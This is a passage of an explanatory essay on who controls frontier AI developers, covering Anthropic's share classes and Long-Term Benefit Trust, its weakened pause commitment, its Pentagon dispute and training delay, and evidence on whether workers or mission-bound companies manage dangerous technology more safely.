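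Amazon and Google have large stakes but no general voting rights. Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to the final prospectus cited in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). If either company sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, those shares become voting Class A stock. Anthropic also put about 5% of the company, in Class N shares, into a fund for charitable giving and other work that supports its mission.

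The founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, together a little under a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they do, they will have about 2% of the profits and still control 50.1% of the general vote, almost exactly like the founder in the earlier example. New Class A shares can't dilute that control. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked existing investors to approve this arrangement.

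The founders control Class F jointly. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote it, its votes follow the split among Class A shares. For example, if Class A holders vote 70 to 30 for a proposal while the founders are deadlocked, Class F also splits 70 to 30, and the public in effect decides the matter. Class F disappears once the founders' jointly owned company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

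### Who needs the trust?

For now, the trust adds little protection against public shareholders. It elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three. But even if the trust did not exist and the general vote filled all seven seats, Class F would let the founders choose the whole board. The trust matters more as a check on the founders and as a safeguard that could outlast them.

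The trust has only a narrow margin as a check on the founders. Its majority is a single seat, and Zinner notes that one of its four seats has an additional approval requirement. The trust also has to fill its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board as it stood on October 7. The trust had chosen Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat was empty. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, its president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred shareholders had elected. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so the trust's directors could not have outvoted the other three if the board had split by who had appointed whom.

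Trustees choose their successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. They must notify the board's nominating committee before appointing a new trustee. Because the trust elects most directors, Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that this committee be independent. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the committee. She therefore hears of a new trustee before the appointment, but notice alone does not let her block it.

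At the time of the filing, the trust had four trustees and one vacancy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined days before the filing (Kahn, 2026). They have experience running institutions and advising governments, but none of them is known mainly for work on AI, so they depend on the company or outside experts to tell them when a model is dangerous. The membership has also changed quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined, but by October he was no longer a trustee.

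### Who can end the trust?

A large supermajority of stockholders can amend the trust without the trustees' consent, one of several ways to amend it described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). In the pre-listing charter, loops found nothing that would let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes.

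The size of the supermajority is less certain. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an entry on a website that uses AI to check its facts, put it at 85% of voting power from November 2025. According to the entry, the earlier threshold was 75%, but this was only one of two alternative routes and excluded some non-voting stock. These figures date from before the listing, when Anthropic had preferred shares and no Class F. The trust agreement that Anthropic filed with its S-1 now governs the threshold, so 85% is the last reported figure and may not be current.

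It matters a great deal which votes count towards the threshold. Suppose it is still 85%, and Class F counts with its usual 50.1%. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points from Class A holders, or about 70% of the Class A votes:

(85 − 50.1) / 49.9 ≈ 0.70

If Class F shares count toward the 85% needed to end the trust, public shareholders could never reach it without the founders, because all their shares together carry only 49.9% of the vote. The founders could not reach it alone either, but with a large majority of ordinary shareholders they could end the trust that is supposed to check them. If Class F does not count, holders of 85% of Class A shares could end the trust. The founders' own Class A shares would then carry roughly a seventh of the vote, close to the 15% they would need to block it.

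Amazon and Google are Anthropic's business partners and together own more than a quarter of the company, but under either version they could not vote to end the trust unless their Class N shares counted.

### A costly delay

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model, its safety staff find a serious fault, and waiting to fix it would cost the company $10 billion in profit. Amodei could decide to wait. If he wanted to release the model anyway, the board could order him not to, and the trust's four directors could pass that order on their own if all four had taken their seats.

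The trust itself could not order a delay. Popular AI notes that the S-1 explicitly denies it authority over day-to-day management or strategy. It could remove its own directors and elect others who favoured a delay, and they could replace Amodei if he resisted. This would be slower and more drastic than OpenAI's arrangement, where a committee of the foundation can halt a release without changing any directors. The trustees would also have to learn of the fault before the release.

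The trust's main power is to choose directors. According to the cover of Anthropic's S-1, the trust's stock has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. Press accounts have sometimes made the trust sound stronger than this. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article published four days before the filing, described it as able to block important decisions.

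Public shareholders who disliked the delay could not vote the directors out. They could sue, and the listing has made that much easier. They now need $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price, whereas before they needed 2% of the shares, which was worth billions. But they would probably lose, because the law protects almost any informed and disinterested decision about how to balance profit against the public benefit. A shareholder who sued for *more* caution would face the same obstacle.

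Lenders and suppliers might have more influence than shareholders. Zinner reports that Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in long-term contractual commitments, of which about $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Nearly all of the total is for computing. Google can tie some of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. The chipmaker Broadcom has committed to lend up to $42 billion to cover rent on equipment. The loans normally carry 9% interest, but the rate rises to 13% during a contractual "Breach Period". If Anthropic had borrowed the full amount, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest.

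*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warned about this kind of pressure, which doesn't depend on anyone's votes. Zinner points out that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to push Anthropic. The listing also reduced the pressure for a while. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the IPO and a private sale of shares alongside it, more than one and a half times the commitments due in that first year. A company with that much cash can afford to wait a few months for a safety fix, but it would find it much harder to stop for several years as the remaining commitments came due.

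### A takeover bid

Suppose another company offers twice the market price for Anthropic and plans to release its models faster. A friendly merger would normally need the board's approval and then a majority of the shareholder vote. The trust's directors could refuse to approve it. If they approved it, the founders could still vote it down with their 50.1%, but public shareholders could not block it on their own.

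The bidder could go around the board and offer to buy shares directly from investors. But even if it bought every Class A share, it would have only 49.9% of the general vote, and the founders would still elect three directors and the trust would elect four. Buying out Amazon and Google wouldn't help, because their shares would become Class A shares and count toward the same 49.9%. Disappointed shareholders could sue over the lost premium, though the MPower ruling suggests that a public benefit corporation's directors have no duty to take the best price.

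Neither the founders nor the trustees would choose between potential owners on safety grounds alone. The founders would give up control of their company in a sale, so they might reject a more careful buyer. The trustees have an advantage here because they would not make money either way.

After the founders left and Class F disappeared, Class A holders would control the whole general vote. Anthropic's board would then split into three groups serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year, so a bidder could not quickly replace even the directors the trust doesn't choose. KSL notes that large American companies have mostly abandoned this arrangement because it makes boards less responsive to shareholders. The trust would keep its seats and become the main protection against public shareholders. But if 85% of the remaining votes could still end the trust, it would also be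 easier to remove than before, because a bidder that bought 85% of Class A could do it alone.

### A weak check or a useful escape route?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety commitments, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the public had little reason to believe in the trust. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, and stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust by a majority the company had not disclosed, so outsiders could not tell whether the trustees were able to do anything stockholders opposed. He also pointed out that the company and stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough can take the trustees to court for neglecting their duties, but the people the trust is meant to protect cannot.

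Some of these complaints no longer apply. Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its S-1, the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, and the biggest outside investors turned out to have no general votes. The last complaint still stands, because Anthropic's trustees answer mainly to the company they oversee and to its owners. OpenAI's foundation, by contrast, answers to two attorneys general who can sue it on the public's behalf.

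Law professors disagree about whether it is a flaw to let a supermajority of stockholders override the trust. Fried and Reiter count this in Anthropic's favour, while Gioino's headline presents it as a Wall Street veto over safety. Both may be right, because an override is a sensible remedy if trustees behave recklessly but dangerous if a large bloc of investors merely wants faster growth. The same voting threshold applies whatever the investors' reasons.

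The filing also leaves room for other changes. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to KSL, if the trust's share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose. This protection is modest, because the rules only require directors to balance several interests, and directors chosen by the new holder would do the balancing.

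Anthropic described its founders in the filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They know the technology far better than the trustees or any pension fund. But they are not accountable to outside shareholders, and the argument for giving them Class F depends on their staying competent and well-meaning. Their behavior under pressure therefore matters at least as much as the trust's.

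### The promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to stop training more capable models if it could not keep their risks within acceptable limits. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with a weaker one. It no longer promised to stop regardless of what rivals did, but it did promise to publish its safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors carried on.

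That argument has some force, because if Anthropic paused and a less careful company took its customers and staff, the world might be no safer. But a commitment to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic dropped its commitment before it had any public shareholders. Private investors, employees and competition may all have influenced that decision, though nobody has shown how much each mattered. Anthropic could also have dropped the commitment for the reason it gave.

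The trust did not prevent the change. Under the earlier policy, the chief executive and another senior officer proposed amendments and the board approved them after consulting the trust, so the trustees could give their opinion but had no veto. They could have tried to replace directors over the change, but the trust had gained the right to elect four directors that same month, and it did not appoint Narasimhan until April. Without a public explanation from the trustees, it is unclear whether they agreed, objected and lost, or did not consider the change worth a confrontation.

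### Refusing the Pentagon

The founders took a more expensive stand in the same month. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that fire without human involvement, risking a contract worth up to $200 million. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its sales to military contractors.

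Anthropic sued, and in March 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. She found that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public statements. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a different law while it considered the case.

This is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes accept a large financial risk for a principle. It is weaker evidence that they would do the same to prevent accidents, because the dispute was over what a customer could do with a model that worked. The publicity may also have won Anthropic other customers. Amodei announced and defended the refusal, and the trust had no visible part in it. A court, rather than Anthropic's structure, protected the company from the government, on grounds that would have applied equally to a company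 under ordinary shareholder control.

### An understated risk

Trustees and directors can act only on dangers they know about. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters for safety because a company whose models improve faster has less time to test each one. In a separate review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

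Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic amended its S-1 to say it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not to its observations of current models.

Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR see internal data, since few outsiders could have corrected the report otherwise. But it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so investors reading the published version had to take METR's word for much of it. If the trustees had relied on the August report alone, they would have started from the same understatement, a problem Boeing's directors allegedly also had with MCAS.

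The approaching listing may have helped prompt the correction. The threat of shareholder lawsuits gives a company's lawyers a strong reason to correct doubtful claims before the company sells shares. The timing fits, though METR's finding or Anthropic's own policy might have been reason enough.

### A delay eleven days after the listing

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). Smaller-scale research continued, and he said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and it would try waiting 14 days before using each new one in its research on making models more capable.

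Anthropic delayed a product shortly after selling shares to the public, much as in the invented case of the faulty model. Nobody outside the company had the votes to object. Investors could judge the decision directly only by buying or selling shares.

| Date | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| November 19 | Offer price | $83 |
| November 19 | Close of first day | about $97 |
| November 20 | Close of second day | $88.91 |
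| Within a week of the listing | Low point | below $83 |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces the delay | |
| December 4 | Four trading days later | about $120 |

The shares were therefore worth much more at the end of that week than soon after the listing. But these prices aren't evidence that investors like caution, or even that they don't mind it.

The direct cost of a six-week delay is too small to show up. Suppose it pushed back every dollar of Anthropic's future profit by six weeks, and investors discounted the future at 8% a year. The company's value would fall by

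1 − 1.08^(−6/52) ≈ 0.9%

or about $1 on a $120 share. The price had fallen by about $8 on the second day of trading alone. Some of the later rise may also have come before the announcement, and Fortune reported in early December that OpenAI's revenue growth was stagnating, which could have lifted a rival's shares. A delay that let competitors take customers could cost far more than 0.9%, but investors might have thought this one too short for that. (One group of forecasters estimated that it would put off dangerous capabilities by only a few days.) They may even have expected better security to make the company more valuable.

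The price is also weak evidence of what would happen in a harder case. Investors tolerated a pause of several weeks at a company that had just raised $117 billion. They have not yet faced a pause that lasts a year, or one that comes when Anthropic needs more money from them.

Amodei announced the delay, and there is no public sign that the trustees asked for it, though they may have encouraged it privately and the directors they chose may have supported it. Up to December 2026, nearly all of the trust's visible acts were appointments. Cuéllar joined, then Anthropic announced that Bernanke had joined, then Stubbs joined, and the trust also chose directors for the board. The company's leaders weakened the promise on pausing, refused the Pentagon and delayed training, so they made both the decisions that Anthropic's critics dislike most and the ones its admirers praise. The trust has not publicly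 opposed the founders on any of these decisions. Until it does, or until the founders have gone, nobody can know whether it would stop a release that Amodei wanted.

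## Would workers be better stewards than investors?

The best reason to think workers might look after a dangerous technology better than investors do is that workers can see problems before the people at the top, as employees did at Boeing, Volkswagen and NASA. At Anthropic, the engineers who test the model would know about a dangerous fault before the trustees, who can learn of it only if someone tells them. But "worker control" can mean at least four different things.

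| Arrangement | Workers' claim on profits | Workers' votes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker cooperative | All or nearly all | All or nearly all | The Mondragon cooperatives in Spain |
| Employee share ownership | Whatever their shares pay | Often few or none | Most AI start-ups |
| Codetermination | None | Usually a third to a half of the supervisory board | Large German companies |
| Informal pressure | None needed | None | Petitions, strikes, leaks and resignations |

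Unions can organise informal pressure and bargain with the employer over pay and safety. Anthropic's Class E shares are an unusual attempt to give staff votes on limited matters without a share of the profits. The distinction matters because a share of the profits, unlike a board seat, gives workers a reason to want the same things as investors.

### Why workers might take more care

Workers often know more than directors, and in some industries they are the first to get hurt. A miner who ignores a weak roof may be under it when it falls. Workers can also stop dangerous work by refusing to do it, whereas a shareholder who objects can usually only sell their shares.

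These advantages vary a lot between industries. Nursing home staff see poor care but don't suffer from it. An AI researcher may know more than anyone about a model's faults, but a global disaster would threaten the researcher about as much as anyone else.

The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras makes a more ambitious argument for worker control in *Firms as Political Entities* (2017). She argues that workers should have a say in governing a company because they invest their labour in it and have to live under its orders. She proposes giving companies two chambers, like a parliament. Shareholders would elect one and workers the other. The two chambers would choose the top managers together, and major decisions would need a majority in both.

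The effect on safety depends on which decisions need a vote. If managers need both chambers' approval to release a product, the workers' chamber can stop a dangerous release on its own. But the shareholders' chamber can prevent workers from delaying a release if managers are free to proceed unless both chambers object. Giving each side a veto favors whatever happens by default, which at a company racing its rivals is usually to go ahead.

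O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, apply similar ideas to AI. They criticise economic growth as a goal for rich countries and argue that companies competing for profit will develop AI unsafely. They suggest turning the main AI laboratories into collectively owned nonprofits, and favour a wider shift towards cooperatives. They cite research suggesting that democratic and nonprofit businesses respond better to people's needs and to environmental problems, but this research is not about preventing rare accidents.

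O'Neill and colleagues also see a problem with worker control, because the people with a stake in AI are "all of humanity, not just the employees of particular companies". They think there is a strong case for national ownership, or for an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. A few thousand well-paid engineers would represent the public no better than a company's shareholders do, and probably less well than the members of a large pension fund.

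### Why workers might do no better

In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), Henry Hansmann argued that workers own so few large companies because owners have to make decisions together, which is difficult when they disagree. Shareholders mostly agree that they want a higher share price, but workers have different jobs, ages and prospects, so a decision that helps some of them may hurt others. Worker ownership has therefore done best where the owners do similar work, as partners in a law firm do.

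Frontier AI developers fit this description badly. Researchers, sales staff and data labelers would have different interests in a vote on delaying a model. Developers also need far more capital than their workers have. Raising $100 billion from 5,000 workers would take $20 million from each. A worker-owned developer could borrow the money, but lenders would demand protections that could give them power over the company even though they owned none of it.

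Workers also have less reason to prevent harm to strangers than harm to themselves. Harm to outsiders is an externality for a cooperative, just as it is for a company with shareholders. The earlier worked example can show how much this matters. In that example, the chance of a disaster was 0.10 × e^(−s), where s was safety spending in billions of dollars, and the disaster would do $1,000 billion of harm.

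Suppose workers with no shares choose the amount. They bear 5% of the cost, because safety spending slightly reduces their pay rises, and a disaster would cost them $10 billion in lost jobs. They want to minimise

0.05s + 0.10 × e^(−s) × 10 = 0.05s + e^(−s)

This is lowest when e^(−s) = 0.05, so s = ln 20, or about 3.0. The workers spend $3.0 billion and leave a 0.5% chance of disaster, compared with 1% under shareholders and 0.1% at the best level for society. So the workers do better than investors, but mainly because they are spending other people's money.

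If the same workers owned the whole company as a cooperative, they would bear the full cost of safety, and in a disaster they would lose the company's $100 billion value as well as their jobs. They would spend ln 11, or about $2.4 billion, on safety, leaving a 0.9% chance of disaster, which is only slightly lower than under the shareholders. The figures are invented, and workers may care about strangers more than the model assumes, but shareholders may too.

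Workers' interests can also conflict with the public's. In 2018, 8,300 housekeepers at Marriott hotels went on strike in nine American cities. Among other things, they wanted Marriott to end an environmental scheme that rewarded guests for skipping daily cleaning, because it had cut the housekeepers' hours. *The power of the people* (Heitz, Wang and Wang, 2024) reports that the local unions won better training, healthcare and parental leave after two months. Marriott dropped the scheme later, during the pandemic, for reasons unrelated to the union. AI staff would face the same conflict if a safety measure meant closing the project they worked on.

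### What worker directors change

Jensen and Meckling predicted in 1979 that workers with power over a company would start "eating it up", turning its assets into benefits for themselves until investors refused to supply more capital. If they were right, a company partly controlled by workers would have less money for everything, including safety.

Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) tested this prediction in *Labor in the Boardroom*, using a change in German law. Until August 1994, workers had a right to a third of the supervisory board seats at nearly all German stock corporations, however small. The reform ended this right at new corporations, unless they grew past 500 employees, but older ones had to keep their worker directors. Jäger and colleagues compared companies incorporated in the two years before the reform with those from the two years after.

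Wages were between 0.4% and 2.3% higher at companies with worker directors, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and the main estimates ruled out an effect above about 4%. The companies did not invest less; if anything, they had more buildings and equipment, and each worker produced 2% to 8% more value. So the prediction that workers would strip the company looks wrong, at least when they hold a third of the seats. But Jäger and colleagues did not measure accidents or pollution, and fewer than a tenth of the companies they studied had more than 500 employees.

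Results elsewhere are similar. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) summarises a study of Finland, which in 1991 gave workers at companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation. Wages rose slightly and productivity rose more. Jäger, Schoefer and a colleague also studied ten major reforms across 14 European countries and found no significant effect on wages or economic growth, though the estimates were imprecise.

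Jäger and Schoefer think the effects of codetermination are small partly because the law gives workers so little power. Worker directors are nearly always in the minority, and even in German companies where they hold half the seats, the shareholders' side can break a tie. Many European companies also consult their staff informally, so a board seat may add little. The research is therefore reassuring about codetermination as it exists, but it is a poor guide to what workers would do with a majority.

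Even worker directors who lose every vote could pass on a warning. The Economic Policy Institute's *Codetermination and power in the workplace* concludes that codetermination mostly works as a friendly way for workers and management to exchange information. Such a source could have helped Boeing's directors, but workers chose half of Volkswagen's board, and it apparently heard nothing about the cheating on emissions tests.

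### Safer mines

The best evidence that organised workers can save lives comes from American coal mines. In *Coal Mine Safety*, Morantz (2013) compared unionised and non-union underground mines from 1993 to 2010, adjusting for differences such as mine size, geology and extraction method. Unionised mines had 14–32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29–83% fewer deaths. Both ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the one for deaths is wide because deaths are rare.

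Unionised mines also reported more injuries in total. Morantz thinks this reflects differences in reporting, since an employer can leave a sore back unreported more easily than a death. Counting only total injuries would suggest that unions made mines more dangerous, as several earlier researchers found.

The miners' union had a safety committee at each mine, which carried out its own inspections and accompanied government inspectors on theirs. In extreme cases, the union's contract with mine owners allowed the committee to close a hazardous section. So the workers had knowledge of the hazards, exposure to them and the power to stop production, a combination few of the other controllers in this comparison have had.

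Studies of coal mines in the 1970s and 1980s, however, found no reduction in injuries or deaths at union mines, and most studies of other industries have found no statistically significant benefit. Morantz suggests that strikes may have interfered with safety efforts in the 1970s, and that the union later became better at using safety rules. The union mines may also have been safer for reasons the data didn't capture, since unions weren't assigned to mines at random.

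### Dangers to everyone else

A miners' committee protects the people who elect it. Heitz and colleagues tested whether workers also protect outsiders by comparing American companies where a union narrowly won a workplace election with those where it narrowly lost. If luck decides close votes, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so later differences should come from the union.

In the year after the vote, the change in the injury rate was about 25 percentage points lower at companies where the union had won than where it had lost. So if the rate stayed level where unions lost, it fell by about a quarter where they won. But the change in carbon dioxide emissions was 59 percentage points higher where unions won, and by the same measure emissions of sulphur oxides more than doubled.

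These figures are too large to take literally. They come from 76 observations for injuries, 111 for carbon dioxide and 36 for sulphur oxides, and the injury result was only weakly significant. A vote at one workplace seems unlikely to raise a large company's emissions by half. The direction is more believable, because it matches the changes in companies' ratings in a larger sample of 312 close elections. Ratings for the treatment of employees improved, while ratings for matters such as emissions and human rights got worse. Some of these effects were stronger at companies short of money, which fits the idea that spending on workers leaves less for everyone else.

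*Labor unions and corporate social responsibility* also found lower ratings at unionised companies, especially those with weak finances. But Boodoo, in *The influence of Unions on Companies' CSR profiles*, found that companies improved one kind of responsibility at the expense of the other only at first. After some experience with unions, they improved both.

Unions may also affect the safety of products. *Labor Unions and Product Quality Failures* found that companies recalled more products after unions narrowly won elections than after they narrowly lost. According to Marginal Revolution's *Labor Unions Reduce Product Quality* (2022), the data include thousands of recalls involving the federal agencies for food and drugs, consumer products and road safety. The study's main explanation is that unions raise costs and so leave companies less to invest in quality. But some of the extra recalls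 could have happened because unionised workers were more willing to report faults, as they seem to be with injuries in mines.

Conflict between workers and owners can also endanger the public, whichever side is to blame. The economists Alan Krueger and Alexandre Mas studied Firestone tyres made at a factory in Decatur, Illinois, during a bitter labour dispute in the 1990s. Those tyres failed unusually often, particularly the ones made while returning strikers worked beside the people who had replaced them.

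Studies of worker directors are more encouraging than those of American unions. Scholz and Vitols (2019) found that German companies with stronger codetermination were more likely to adopt targets for reducing pollution, but no more likely to make symbolic gestures such as joining the UN Global Compact. *Employee Voice and Corporate Governance* (Bartosch, Nicklich and Jackson, 2026) concluded that workers' representatives inside German companies are an important source of support for environmental change. *Board-level employee representation and corporate sustainability* (Cavaco, Crifo and Reberioux, 2025) found that employee directors made French companies more likely to link executives' pay to social responsibility, especially if the directors sat on the committee that set the pay.

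The difference may come from the workers' roles. American unions bargain for a larger share of the money, while German worker directors see the whole company's plans and leave most wage bargaining to others. But the two sets of studies also measure different things. Pollution targets and bonus schemes are promises to behave better, while Heitz and colleagues measured emissions themselves, in a tiny sample.

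### What AI employees have asked for

AI employees have few formal votes, so they have mostly used informal pressure. The table lists some of their main campaigns, except the OpenAI letter of November 2023.

| Date | Who took part | What they wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | About 4,000 Google employees | Leave Project Maven and build no technology for war | Google let the contract expire and ruled out AI weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025 |
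| June 2024 | 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Freedom to warn the public about risks | OpenAI said it already had ways to raise concerns |
| 2024–2025 | More than 1,500 signers of a petition at Microsoft | End contracts with the Israeli military | Microsoft cut one military unit off from some services and dismissed several protesters |
| April 2025 | About 300 Google DeepMind staff in London | Join a union to challenge military work | Staff voted in May 2026 to seek union recognition |
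| November 2025 | More than 1,000 Amazon employees | Clean energy for AI, a say in its use, and no AI for violence or mass deportation | Amazon defended its record |
| February 2026 | More than 360 Google and OpenAI employees at first, and hundreds more later | Refuse the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous weapons | OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, then tightened the terms on surveillance |
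| April 2026 | About 600 Google employees | Refuse classified military work | Google agreed to such work anyway |

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen Google employees resigned over it, and in June 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract. This was a success for the workers, but a limited one. The contract was reportedly worth as little as $9 million at first, a trivial amount for Google, and other companies took over the work. Google also dropped its promise not to build AI weapons less than seven years after making it.

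The 2024 letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, is the only one in the table mainly about catastrophic accidents and loss of control. Its 13 signers, six of them anonymous, wanted companies to stop banning criticism, encourage open criticism, create an anonymous way to reach directors and regulators, and not punish staff who went public after other methods had failed. The signers wanted information to be shared more freely, which would have helped at Boeing and NASA, but they did not ask for any power over what the companies released.

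In their February 2026 letter, the employees supported Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI almost immediately announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said it contained similar limits, but after criticism from staff and the public he conceded that the company had rushed, and OpenAI added clearer language on surveillance. The deal continued after Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned that March, saying the company had not thought hard enough about surveillance and weapons.

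Two other resignations that February had no visible effect on policy either. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left with a public letter. It warned that the world was in peril and said he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. One resignation rarely harms a large company much, and it removes someone who might have objected to the next decision.

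Staff campaigns seem to work better when a larger share of the workforce signs. The 4,000 people who signed the Maven letter were about 5% of the workforce of Google's parent company, while the 600 who signed in April 2026 were about 0.3%. When OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated, 91% of them had signed, and they had other jobs to go to. But these campaigns also differed in their timing and in what was at stake. Shortly before the 2026 campaign, the American government had punished Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon, which gave Google's managers a strong reason to ignore their staff.

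The union drive at DeepMind might have a more lasting effect. If an employer refuses to recognise a union, British law lets the union apply for compulsory recognition, but this guarantees bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. Staff would still have to persuade Google to bargain over which customers it serves or which models it releases.

### When employees are also investors

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that many AI employees have become "superstakeholders", people the company can't do without who also have a large claim on its future profits. Start-ups are short of cash, so they pay scarce researchers partly in shares. An employee who gets only a salary tends to prefer a stable company, because they could lose their job if a gamble fails and gain little if it succeeds. An employee with shares has more reason to gamble, because success could make them rich. AI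 researchers also have less to fear from failure than most workers, since a rival would quickly hire them.

OpenAI's sales of employee shares show how much money workers can have at stake. A sale in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. In October 2025 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. Ignoring dilution, a 0.001% stake rose from $290,000 to $800,000 and then to $5 million. Someone waiting for the next sale has an obvious reason to worry about anything that might lower the price.

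The worked example roughly shows how owning shares could change workers' choices. Workers without shares left a 0.5% chance of disaster. If they also own 20% of the company, they bear 24% of the cost of safety (5% through their pay and a fifth of the other 95% through their shares), and a disaster would cost them $30 billion. They then spend about $2.5 billion on safety instead of $3.0 billion, and the risk rises to 0.8%. This moves them more than halfway towards the choice that outside shareholders would make.

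Owning shares does not seem to stop employees from caring about outsiders. Lee et al. found that American listed companies with broad employee share ownership had better environmental performance between 2009 and 2016, and that unions strengthened the link. This is only a correlation, however, and a small shareholding at an established company is very different from a stake that could let a researcher retire at 35.

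The protests also count against the strongest version of the argument, because many of the people who signed had valuable shares. But they were usually objecting to a single contract, which was unlikely to affect the share price much. Asking OpenAI or Anthropic to stop training new models for a year would be a much harder test, and none of these campaigns did that.

A few employees have been willing to lose a lot of money. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and threatened to cancel the shares of those who refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign when he left that April. He expected to lose about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox revealed the policy, OpenAI abandoned it and said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. Kokotajlo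 kept his, and helped publish the Right to Warn letter.

His case shows that a company can use shares to try to buy employees' silence, and that this doesn't always work. It is hard to know how many others signed and said nothing. The people who care most about safety may be the most likely to leave, so a company could become less cautious even if none of its employees changed their minds. Some of those who left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 founded Anthropic, which gave them far more influence than resigning alone would have, but also created another competitor.

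### Paying for caution

A company could try to make its employees' shares reward safety. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests share awards that pay out more after three years if the company meets safety goals and less if accidents happen. The paper also proposes an outside referee, similar to Anthropic's trust, because someone would have to measure safety and directors who had drifted from the mission might set easy goals. But a danger may take much longer than three years to appear, and few researchers would accept pay that arrived decades later.

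Alternatively, the company could borrow money and pay its staff in cash. The article describes bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and others that turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Either would make abandoning the mission expensive for existing shareholders. But a frontier AI developer needs tens of billions of dollars, and it would be hard to find enough lenders who would accept a poor return for the sake of safety.

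Even employees with the right incentives need a credible threat to withhold their work if managers are to take them seriously. AI staff have had one because their skills were scarce, but METR's estimate that AI is already accelerating Anthropic's research suggests this may not last. If models take over most of the work of building their successors, a company could lose much of its research staff and carry on. Managers would then have less reason to listen to the people who understood the danger.

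## Do AI companies bound to a mission behave more safely than the others?

Workers control none of the leading AI companies, and ordinary investors control hardly any. The table shows who held power at seven developers in December 2026.

| Company | Main owners | Who controls the votes | Legal duty to a mission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside investors, including Amazon and Google | The co-founders have 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust elects most of the directors | Yes, as a public benefit corporation |
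| OpenAI | Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, employees and other investors | The foundation appoints every director | Yes, and the mission comes first on safety |
| Alphabet (owns Google DeepMind) | Outside shareholders | Insiders, mainly Google's two founders, hold nearly all of a share class with 58.9% | No |
| Meta | Outside shareholders | Founder Mark Zuckerberg has 60.8% | No |
| SpaceX (owns xAI) | Founder Elon Musk | Musk has more than 82% | No |
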